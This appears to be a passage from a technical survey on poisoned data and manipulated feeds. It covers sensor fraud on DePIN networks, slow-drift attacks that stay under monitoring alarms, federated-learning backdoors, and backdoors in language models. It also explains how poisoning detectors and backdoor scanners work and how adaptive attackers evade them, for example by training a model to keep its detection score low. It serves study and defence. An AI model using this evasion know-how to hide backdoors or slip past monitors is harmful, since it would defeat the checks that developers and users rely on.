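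Decentralised physical infrastructure networks (DePIN) pay people to run devices, which gives the owners a reason to fake data even if they don't care what the data shows. WeatherXM, for example, rewards the owners of weather stations with crypto tokens. Suppose a network shares $10,000 a month equally among 1,000 stations, so each earns $10. Someone who enrols 1,000 imaginary stations will collect $5,000 a month, and the honest owners' income will fall by half.

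The imaginary stations' readings only have to be plausible. The easiest source would be a public weather forecast, perhaps with a little noise added. Most of these readings would be nearly right, so they might pass an accuracy check, but they would be worthless because they would contain no information beyond the forecast. If a developer used them to test a forecasting model, the model would look better than it is, since the test data would partly consist of forecasts.

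Owners have faked the locations of their hotspots on Helium, a network that pays people to run these radio base stations for sensors and other small devices. *Federated Infrastructure* (Jagtap, Yen and colleagues, 2021) describes the network. Helium wanted to pay for coverage over a wide area, so it needed evidence of where the hotspots were. Owners declared the locations, and hotspots periodically sent out radio signals. Other hotspots that received the signals acted as witnesses.

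One person can own several witnesses. If someone keeps several hotspots in one room but declares addresses across a city, the hotspots will receive one another's signals, and their reports will look like evidence of good coverage. Users called this "gaming". Helium first refused rewards for witnesses whose declared locations were too close together, but owners could get around this by declaring false ones. It later adopted a denylist, proposed in *Validator Denylist*, to exclude hotspots whose records looked suspicious.

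A denylist can catch honest owners, because unusual terrain or a tall antenna can also produce a strange pattern of witnesses. Those owners then have to prove where their boxes are. The network also has to trust whoever compiles the list, although part of its appeal was that nobody had to trust a central company to run it.

Fake locations do more damage in networks that sell sensor data than in networks that pay for coverage, because customers are less likely to notice them. Someone who sends a message through Helium soon finds out if a hotspot isn't there, but a customer who buys a year of temperature readings may never learn that the station was in the wrong valley.

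### Why slow drift is hard to notice

A small sensor error that lasts for months would corrupt a model more effectively than the single high reading a bettor needs, and it is much harder to detect.

Monitoring software usually compares each new reading with what it expects from recent ones. Suppose a pipe in a factory normally has a temperature of 20°C, and software keeps a running estimate b of the normal value:

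bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + λ(xₜ − bₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the reading on day t, and λ sets how fast the estimate adapts. With λ = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward each new reading. The software raises an alarm if a reading is more than 3 degrees from the previous day's estimate.

A jump of 5 degrees sets off the alarm at once. Now suppose an attacker raises the reading by 0.2 degrees a day:

| Day | False increase in the reading | Gap between reading and estimate | Alarm |
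|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.3 | No |
| 30 | 6.0 | 1.9 | No |
| 60 | 12.0 | 2.0 | No |

The estimate follows the false readings upward, so the gap between them never exceeds d/λ, where d is the daily increase. Here the limit is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 degrees. Any drift of less than 0.3 degrees a day would never trigger the alarm, however large the total error became.

If the estimate stayed fixed at 20 degrees, the alarm would sound on day 16. But readings also change without an attack as summer comes, machines wear out and dust collects on sensors, so a fixed estimate would eventually cause false alarms every day. Engineers set λ above zero to avoid this, but each increase lets an attacker change the readings more without setting off the alarm.

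Drift is also harder to investigate, because a slow change gives investigators no specific time at which to check who was near the sensor. The jumps at Charles de Gaulle had exact times, which people could compare with bets, humidity and readings from other stations. Where each contract covers one degree, bettors could often have changed the winner by adding a single degree on a hot afternoon, which would have looked far less odd than five degrees in the evening.

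The attacker needs lasting control of the sensor, so heating it once is not enough. A technician who recalibrates the device may undo months of tampering. Nearby sensors that are working properly can also expose the drift, unless whatever causes it affects them all in the same way.

### Models that retrain on live readings

Many industrial models face the same problem as the running estimate. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied neural networks that watch over plants such as waterworks. The networks were autoencoders, which learn to compress a set of sensor signals and then reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained on normal operation reconstructs normal signals well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack:

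error = ‖x − f(x; Θ)‖²

In this formula, x is the list of sensor readings and f(x; Θ) is the network's reconstruction. Operators retrain the detector on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore influence what the detector later treats as normal.

In the simpler of the researchers' two methods, the attacker feeds the detector a series of signals that change gradually from the normal signal to the one the attacker wants to send. Each is close enough to the last to pass the detector, and retraining on it keeps the reconstruction error low for the next, including the real attack at the end. The second method calculates the poison from the way training changes the detector's parameters, as attacks on image classifiers do. Both worked on synthetic signals and on data from a real industrial system, though the researchers assumed that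 the attacker knew a good deal about the detector.

Poisoned readings can also plant a backdoor in a forecasting model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *BackTime*, using data that included measurements from road traffic sensors in California. They altered a small part of the training data so that a faint pattern in the readings was always followed by traffic the attacker had chosen. The trained model forecast normally until the pattern appeared, then predicted the attacker's chosen traffic. Someone who could later influence a few sensors, for example with fake phones on a road, could use the backdoor to make the model forecast a jam. The pattern would have to survive any smoothing and cleaning the operator applies to the readings before they reach the model.

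### Malicious updates from ordinary devices

In federated learning a central operator can't look for drift or jumps at all, because the readings stay on the devices. Suppose 100 electricity meters take part, each with 1,000 readings. The server weights updates by the number of readings, so each meter has a weight of 1/100. If one meter falsely reports 99,000 readings, the total becomes 198,000 and that meter's weight rises to one half. A server can prevent this by giving every device the same weight, but the attacker can instead multiply the update itself by 100. Late in training, honest devices' updates are small and partly cancel out, so the new model will be close to

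Θ + (1/100) · 100Δ = Θ + Δ

where Δ is the whole change that the attacker wanted. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, with image classifiers and a model that predicts the next word. An attacker who took part in a single round could make the shared model respond to the backdoor every time, straight after that round.

An update 100 times the normal size is easy to spot, and a server can limit the size of updates. The attacker then has to send many small updates over many rounds, which is another form of drift.

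The attacker may not even control the device that sends the update. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) studied a security system for homes with smart cameras, plugs and similar devices. In each home, a gateway monitors the devices' network traffic and trains a model of what is normal. A server combines the gateways' models. The researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over some of the devices but none of the gateways.

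The hijacked devices mixed small amounts of malicious traffic into their usual traffic. The gateways, which were not compromised themselves, trained on this traffic and sent their updates as normal, so the combined model learned to classify the malicious traffic as normal. In tests with data from 46 devices, the attack got past the defences against federated poisoning that were current at the time, because those defences look for updates that differ sharply from the rest, and these updates did not. The attack depended on getting the amount of malicious traffic right, because too much would have triggered the existing model's alarm and too little would not have changed the model.

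Fake devices can take part in training as well. Mobile phone companies can use federated learning to predict how much data each base station will carry, so that they can plan capacity without pooling their records. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024), Zhang, Fang and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds fake base stations and sends updates that make the shared model's predictions less accurate. The fake stations needed no traffic records, and the attacker needed to know little more than the current model, which the server sends to every participant. A phone company knows its own base stations, so this attack seems more plausible where anybody can enrol a device, as on the networks that pay for data.

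## Detecting poisoned data and manipulated feeds

Detectors look for the traces an attack leaves, some of which are unavoidable. Poisoned examples must push a model's parameters toward the behaviour the attacker wants, and a backdoored model must respond to its trigger. A false price must differ from the true one when a smart contract uses it. Attackers can usually avoid other traces, such as odd wording in a document, but many detectors that use little compute check only for those.

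### Filters that look for unusual text

An outlier filter scores each training example by how unusual it is and discards the extremes. For text, the most common score is perplexity, which measures how hard the words are to predict. Documents full of random tokens should score very high.

Perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model predicts poorly, can miss fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on backdoors hidden in data that developers might use to raise their models' test scores. When limited to flagging at most 5 percent of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8, 0 and 0 percent of the poisoned ones on three datasets. Flagging 5 percent of examples at random would have caught more. The poison was easier to predict than the clean text. In a dataset of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones.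 A filter that flagged unusually predictable text might have caught these examples, but it would miss gibberish, and a defender doesn't know in advance which kind of poison to expect.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three other anomaly detectors and an AI model that judged each example's quality. Most versions found no poisoned examples, because the poison looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

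It was unclear whether developers' filters would stop Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds faulty code and text to crawlers, until Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested its output. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of these, 68 percent contained broken logic, a made-up fact or a misused or nonexistent function. The researchers then ran the responses through four public pipelines for preparing training data:

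| Share that passed | StarCoder2 (code) | C4 (text) | FineWeb (text) | DCLM (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered real data | 95.0% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

The real text did worse partly because only 28 percent of it was in English. The code pipeline hardly distinguished good code from bad. About 66.5 percent of the code the researchers checked was defective before filtering, and 65.2 percent of what passed was defective.

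The text pipelines removed many documents because of their format. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which real technical documentation breaks even more often. In another test, 91.9 percent of computer-generated nonsense pages passed FineWeb when their paragraphs ended with punctuation, compared with 16.4 percent when they did not.

Checking the content is harder. Only 3 percent of the Poison Fountain code tried to load a software library that the researchers couldn't identify, compared with 10 percent in a curated collection of real code. Six language models also judged the documents, but their agreement with the human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

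For now, Poison Fountain's main obstacle seems to be reaching the datasets. Zhang and colleagues found only 14 documents from its main feed in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. There may be more on participating websites the researchers didn't know about, and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect. StarCoder2's pipeline takes code from public repositories, so Poison Fountain's code would also have to reach one of those.

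### One poisoned document in a million

Suppose a much better filter catches 99 percent of poisoned documents and flags only 1 percent of clean ones. In a dataset of one billion documents, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would flag 990 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, or roughly 10,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

This is the **base-rate problem**. If r is the poisoned share of the data, t the share of poison that the filter catches and f the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned is

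r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

| Poisoned share of the data | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned | Clean documents flagged per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 10 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Researchers often test filters on data that is 10 percent poisoned, which makes the filters look excellent. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) warns of the same problem with detectors for documents planted in the text collections that chatbots search.

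How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Someone reading 100 of them a day would need about 100 days to find a poisoned one. But a developer who deletes them all loses only 1 percent of the clean data, far less than ordinary quality filters remove. Deleting them is worthwhile unless the false alarms fall mainly on one kind of text, such as technical documentation.

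A filter can also work without catching every poisoned document. The simplest backdoors worked with about 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, so removing 60 percent of the 250 could be enough to prevent one. An attacker can respond by planting more documents, but would need to plant about 25,000 to get 250 past a filter that catches 99 percent.

### Spectral signatures

Other detectors examine how an example affects the model. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that the representations of poisoned images tend to be shifted in a shared direction, because the network learns to treat the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label. Their method has five steps:

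1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of every example and subtract the average, R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

Suppose 95 clean and 5 poisoned images have the same label. Within each group, the representations have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the centre of the poisoned group is 12 units from the centre of the clean one. The overall average therefore lies 0.6 units from the clean centre. Along the line between the two centres, the variance is

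1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.84

It is still 1 in every other direction, so v points along this line. A typical poisoned image scores about (12 − 0.6)² = 130, while a typical clean one scores between 1 and 2.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 per label. Adding 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify about 90 percent of test images with the trigger, which could be a single coloured pixel. After the researchers removed the high-scoring images and retrained the network, its error rate on images with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of a clean network's. The method did not work on raw pixels, where natural variation between images hid the trigger.

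In this test, the poisoned images were equal to 5 percent of the clean images with the same label. Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here d is the distance between the groups' averages, σ² is the largest variance within either group, and ε is the poisoned share. The distance must be at least about 11σ when the poisoned share is 5 percent, and about 2,450σ when it is one in a million. The method may still work at shorter distances, but a share as small as one in a million barely affects the direction in which the data varies most. Ordinary pretraining text also has no labels to group it by.

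*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on code. For the fine-tuning of language models, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use gradients, which show how training on an example would change the parameters. They found that clean examples mostly push the parameters in a few main directions, while poisoned ones spread the push more evenly. They measure the strength of the push in the 16 strongest directions, divide each by the total to get shares pⱼ, and calculate

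H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all are equally strong. The filter removes examples with a high H.

With 10 percent of the data poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned example in tests on four datasets with four kinds of trigger, and no backdoor worked afterwards. Its accuracy figures for one dataset, WebQA, imply that it also removed 8 to 10 percent of the clean examples. An older method, GraCeFul, removed no clean examples from WebQA but missed about a tenth of the poison, which was too little to plant a working backdoor.

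These attacks were fairly easy to detect. They all made the model add the same malicious link to its answers, so searching the data for repeated phrases might also have revealed them.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Influence methods start with a model's bad answer and look for the training examples that caused it. The exact test is to remove one example at a time and retrain the model, but that would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result from gradients, but in a model with billions of parameters, each example's effect is spread so thinly that it is hard to distinguish from noise.

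Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare representations instead. For each training example, they join two lists of numbers. One is the model's representation at the end of the prompt, and the other shows how a representation would have to change to produce the start of the response. They build the same combined list, h, for the bad answer and calculate

score = cos(h of training example, h of bad answer)

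The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at least 99.9 percent of the 100 highest-scoring examples were part of the planted backdoor. With influence functions, the figure was 3 to 5 percent.

Li and colleagues' method is much better than any text filter, but it requires somebody to have already seen the backdoor work, so it can help an investigator clean up a fine-tuning dataset after an incident but can't give advance warning. It also requires processing every training example with the model, which for a full pretraining dataset could take nearly as much computing as the original training.

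An influence method, which compares gradients, might find poison that a text search can't. *Winter Soldier* planted a secret using passages that never contained it and made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens. These passages pushed the model's parameters in much the same direction as the secret would have, which a comparison of gradients could detect.

### Scanning a finished model

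Many organisations download finished models and never see the training data, so they have to look for backdoors in the model itself. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models when the researchers had other models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

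Sometimes the search finds a trigger that nobody planted. A classifier trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reporting this shortcut as sabotage would be a false alarm, but an attacker could still exploit it like a backdoor.

Reese and colleagues consider finding triggers in large language models an unsolved problem, because the models accept too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Less than two weeks after their report, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that narrows the search by using what the model has memorized. When given only the formatting markers of a chat, a model tends to write out pieces of its training data, including poisoned examples. The scanner searches this text for fragments that could be triggers.

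The scanner then tests how the model responds to each fragment. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, because the output varied. It found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested.

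The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so customers can't use it on a model they can only reach over the internet. And some backdoors may not leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. This was a test of the scanner's basic assumption, not of Microsoft's full method. Poison written as plain technical notes, like that of Hu and colleagues, may also be harder to extract because it doesn't look like a chat.

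Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the base model that somebody fine-tuned to make the suspect. Subtracting the base model's parameters leaves the change, ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measures how strongly this change affects the token's representation x(k):

σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

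Fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others even when there is no backdoor, so Khilar also computes σ(k) for several clean fine-tuned models. If μ(k) is the average for a token and s(k) its standard deviation, the adjusted score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

For the test trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was always part of the trigger. A related detection test flagged none of six clean models. But the models had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the method may not work on large ones.

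### Price checks on a blockchain

A smart contract can check a reported price before acting on it. One common check is a limit on price jumps. With a limit of 10 percent, the contract rejects a new price Pₜ if

|Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁| / Pₜ₋₁ > 0.1

YieldBlox had this limit when an attacker raised the reported price of the USTRY token a hundredfold. Blockaid's *73% Quarantined* explains that the check compared each price only with the one from the previous five-minute window. The false price lasted for two windows, so the second comparison showed no change and the check accepted the price.

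Comparing each price with the last one accepted would have prevented this. But after a real fall of more than 10 percent, the contract would keep rejecting the correct price until it recovered or somebody intervened. An attacker could also raise the price by 10 percent at a time, multiplying it by 100 in 49 steps, or about four hours with five-minute windows.

A **staleness check** rejects old prices. If an oracle normally updates its price at least once an hour, as Chainlink's ether feed does, a contract could reject any price more than 70 minutes old. This catches a feed that has stopped updating, but not a false price with a recent timestamp. The contract should also reject prices with future timestamps, like those reportedly used in the theft from Ostium.

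A **minimum-liquidity rule** ignores prices from markets with too little trading. During the YieldBlox attack, the exchange that the oracle used had no other offers to buy or sell USTRY. The rule can require a minimum amount of past trading, but attackers can fake that cheaply by trading between two of their own accounts. Standing offers are riskier to fake, because anyone can accept an offer to buy at an inflated price.

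A **circuit breaker** pauses a contract when something looks wrong. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) simulated a set of defences that included a circuit breaker and price averaging in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*. The defences cut price distortion from 55.56 percent to less than 5 percent. The simulation used common attacks, so an attacker who adapted to the thresholds might do better.

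Pausing also carries risks. Depending on what the contract stops, borrowers may be unable to add collateral and lenders may be unable to liquidate bad loans while prices fall. Someone might also trigger the pause deliberately. A pause can also come too late, as at Bonzo Lend, which paused lending about 50 minutes after the main theft.

Developers can also scan contracts for weaknesses before an attack. Wu and colleagues tested seven tools on their collection of 276 real attacks, and the best tool found only 50.4 percent of them. The tools mostly searched for known patterns. Some raised false alarms because they did not check whether an attacker could control the suspicious value.

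DeFiScreener, a tool built by Cao and colleagues, did better by comparing a contract's functions with code from past thefts. It caught 98.55 percent of the attacks in their main test, and 84.3 percent of its alerts were correct. When it had no earlier example of the same attack, it caught 14 of 17, or 82 percent. The share of correct alerts would probably be lower in practice, because most functions in real contracts have never been part of a theft.

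### How Stellar's validators froze the YieldBlox money

The YieldBlox attacker borrowed about 61 million XLM, the Stellar blockchain's own currency, and 1 million USDC. The attacker then began sending the money to exchanges, other wallets and other blockchains.

The companies that issue some tokens can freeze them, but nobody has that power over XLM. Only the operators of Stellar's main validators could stop the money, by rejecting the attacker's transactions. Blockaid, a security company, traced the transfers and identified the accounts involved. The operators then set their validators to block those accounts, which left the attacker unable to move about 48 million XLM, worth $7.3 million, or a little over 70 percent of the total loss.

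Blockaid sells this kind of monitoring and has an interest in presenting it as decisive, but the validators did need to know which accounts to block. The validators could not recover money that had already left Stellar, including about $1.7 million in USDC.

The freeze was less drastic than the rollback that Cronos used after the Tectonic theft, because it did not affect other people's transactions. It still required a small group of operators to decide whose money could move. If they had blocked the wrong account, an innocent user would have lost access to their money without a hearing.

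### Attackers who know the detector

A detector that works on today's attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. Defenders reply that avoiding detection makes an attack harder or weaker. For example, the attacker may need more poisoned documents or more money, or may end up with a less effective backdoor. Researchers have tested this by carrying out attacks themselves.

The spectral method failed such a test. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes an attack that includes some images with the trigger but the correct label. These images weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the poisoned images no longer stand out in the network's representations. The attacker also varies the trigger during training, which helps keep the backdoor working.

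Khilar tested the weight-reading method against several adaptive attacks:

| What the attacker does | Models in which the method found the trigger |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the early layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Does this, then retrains the early layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves more layers unchanged, then adds random noise to them | 0 of 8 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

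Evading detection did not weaken the backdoors in the last two cases, where they still worked every time. When the attacker trained the model to keep the score low, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but the method missed it when combining the results from all parts. A better way of combining the results might detect the trigger, until attackers adapted to that too.

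These attackers controlled the training. An attacker who only publishes web pages can't choose which layers a developer trains or add a penalty for a high score. The failures therefore matter most to people who download models from strangers.

Backdoors can sometimes be detected even when the attacker controls the training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested a backdoor whose training had penalised visible differences between the model's internal activity with and without the trigger. Two detectors that look for such differences did little better than chance. An influence-based detector remained nearly perfect, but the backdoor hadn't been trained to evade it. Evasion can also make a model perform worse. Khilar cites an experiment in which hiding a model's internal activity made it worse at writing database queries.

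Khilar reviews proofs that an attacker who sets a network's parameters directly can hide a backdoor from any practical test, at least in certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions. These proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned data. Kaneko argues that a trigger simple enough for a model to learn from examples is also simple enough for someone with the parameters to reconstruct.

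Outsiders who poison web data can test their poison against public pipelines, though they can't see a company's private filters. They can also keep changing the poison. Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect immediately on every participating website. The service generates new text for every request, so a list of known poisoned documents would be of little use.

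Attackers on a blockchain can read most contracts' checks in the public code and rehearse on a copy, so a check has to make the attack expensive even for someone who knows exactly how the check works. If YieldBlox had compared each price with the last one accepted, the attacker would have needed about four hours to raise the price of USTRY. During that time, anyone who owned the token could have sold it to the attacker at the inflated price.

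## Using many sources to outweigh false ones

A system doesn't have to identify false data if it has enough true data to outweigh it. Chainlink's median relies on this idea, and so does anyone who expects a few hundred planted pages to disappear among billions. The argument makes three assumptions:

- Most of the sources are honest.
- Their errors are independent.
- No attack moves them all together.

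When all of these conditions hold, adding sources makes the majority answer much more reliable. If each source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time, the majority of 101 independent sources will be wrong on fewer than one in ten million questions.

Even a little dependence removes most of this benefit. Suppose n thermometers each have a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average reading, a measure of its uncertainty, is

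σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the thermometers' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging a hundred readings reduces the variance to a hundredth of σ², the variance of a single reading. With ρ = 0.1, it falls only to about a ninth of σ², and no number of thermometers could get it below a tenth. A calibration fault at one manufacturer could cause that much correlation. Errors can also be correlated across web pages, which copy one another, and across AI models, which learn from many of the same pages.

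The formula covers only random errors. If somebody warms the air around all hundred thermometers by 5 degrees, the average and the median both rise by 5 degrees, and the readings still agree as closely as before. The jumps at Charles de Gaulle stood out because nearby stations did not record them.

Whether most sources are honest depends on who can become a source. *A Trustworthy and Consistent Blockchain Oracle Scheme for Industrial Internet of Things* (Liu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proposes that reporters pay a deposit and earn a reputation for speed and accuracy. A lottery that favours reputable reporters then picks who answers each request. Nobody can predict the winners, so an attacker doesn't know whom to bribe. In simulations where 10 percent of reporters were malicious, the scheme was about 4 percent more accurate than conventional ones. But all the reporters query the same data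 source, so the scheme can't help if someone has manipulated that source.

### The median and Krum in federated learning

In federated learning, the sources are the participating devices or organisations, and one oversized update can control the average. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no choice of weights for the participants prevents this. Researchers have therefore designed robust aggregation rules, which limit the influence of extreme values when combining updates.

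The simplest such rule is the **coordinate-wise median**. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it received and keeps the middle one. If most participants are honest, the result lies within the range of the honest values, just as the median of a committee's price reports does.

This guarantee is less useful for model updates than for prices. Honest reports of ether's price usually differ by a fraction of a percent, but honest updates are computed from different data and may even move a parameter in opposite directions. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest participant but moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

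**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian ruler who attacked the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Suppose there are n participants, of whom at most f are malicious. For each update Vᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

score(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

It then uses only the update with the lowest score. Krum needs n to be greater than 2f + 2, and its proof assumes that honest participants draw their data independently from the same distribution.

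In an example with seven participants, two are malicious and the model has a single parameter. The honest updates are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, and both attackers send 9. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three closest other updates. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.09. Each 9 is identical to the other 9, but its next two neighbours are 1.6 and 1.2, so it scores 0² + 7.4² + 7.8² = 115.6.

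Ignoring distant updates prevents an attack that would work if the server simply chose the update closest to all the others. Most of the attackers could send extreme values that dragged the centre of the group far away, and one more could send an update at that new centre, which the server would then choose.

The strength of Krum's guarantee depends on how much honest updates differ and how many attackers there are. According to *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the squared distance between the output of a slightly modified Krum and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, where

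κ = 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

With 100 participants, κ rises from 6.75 with 10 attackers to 18 with 40 and 153 with 49. An honest majority of 51 to 49 therefore satisfies the assumption but guarantees very little.

### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

An attacker can beat Krum by exploiting the number of parameters in a model. Suppose honest updates differ by about 0.01 on each of a million parameters. The distance between two of them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can copy the average honest update and change a single parameter by nearly 10, a thousand times the normal difference, without the update looking unusually distant. *Cronus* (2019) describes this attack and Bulyan, the rule designed to stop it. Bulyan uses Krum to select a group of updates, then discards extreme values for each parameter separately. It needs at least 4f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers,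 so attackers must make up less than a quarter of the group.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that changing many parameters slightly defeats Bulyan too. The corrupted participants estimate each parameter's average and standard deviation from their own data, then all send the same value for it, between 0.2 and 1.5 standard deviations from the average. Some honest participants' values are further from the average, so the false updates look more typical than some real ones.

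In one experiment, a fifth of the participants shifted every parameter by one standard deviation while training an image classifier that reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. The table shows how much of that accuracy it lost. (A trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest.)

| How the server combined updates | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
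| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Every defence did worse than having none. Plain averaging diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, while Krum often chose a malicious update and used only that. Baruch and colleagues don't recommend plain averaging, because much simpler attacks defeat it. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could also assign one device to attack the average and the rest to attack the robust rules.

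Other researchers have got similar results against Krum. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds when one of ten participants was malicious. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) used optimisation to find, in each round, the updates that would push the model furthest in the wrong direction and still be accepted by the aggregation rule. They raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier trained with Krum from 11 to 75 percent.

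These attackers mostly coordinated their updates, which would be hard to do across thousands of hacked phones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't need coordination. Each compromised device works alone, using only its own data and the models the server has sent it, and adds a shift in a direction fixed in advance. The attack got past eight defences. It suits malware, which can give many infected devices the same goal without further communication.

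An attacker can skew a model without sending a false update. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a mimic attack, in which the malicious participants all copy one honest participant, so the model learns too much from that participant's data and too little from everyone else's. A filter that judges updates by their content can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original.

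Of the 17 defences in that benchmark, 16 assume that most participants are honest. The exception, FLTrust, gives the server a small dataset known to be clean. The server computes its own update from this data and discards any participant's update that points in an opposing direction. Mouri and colleagues found that such a dataset helps against their attack, but they object that federated learning is supposed to work without the server holding any participants' data. The clean dataset could perhaps come from elsewhere, but the defence would then depend on the quality of that one source.

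### A billion phones or four hospitals

How much these attacks matter depends on how many participants an attacker can control. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that published attacks often assume control of up to 25 percent of participants. That would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations.

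When Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that 1 percent of participants were compromised, attacks on robust rules lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in most settings. Limiting the size of each update worked about as well as more sophisticated rules. But with the plain average, malicious updates from only 0.01 percent of participants lowered accuracy on a handwriting task from 83.4 to 73.4 percent. At Gboard's scale, 0.01 percent is 100,000 phones, which malware could plausibly infect.

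Two of the paper's four authors work at Google, which uses federated learning in its products. The study covers only attacks meant to make a model worse overall, so it doesn't show that 1 percent of participants would be too few to plant a backdoor. Where anyone can enrol imaginary devices, as on some networks that pay for sensor data, reaching 25 percent may be cheap.

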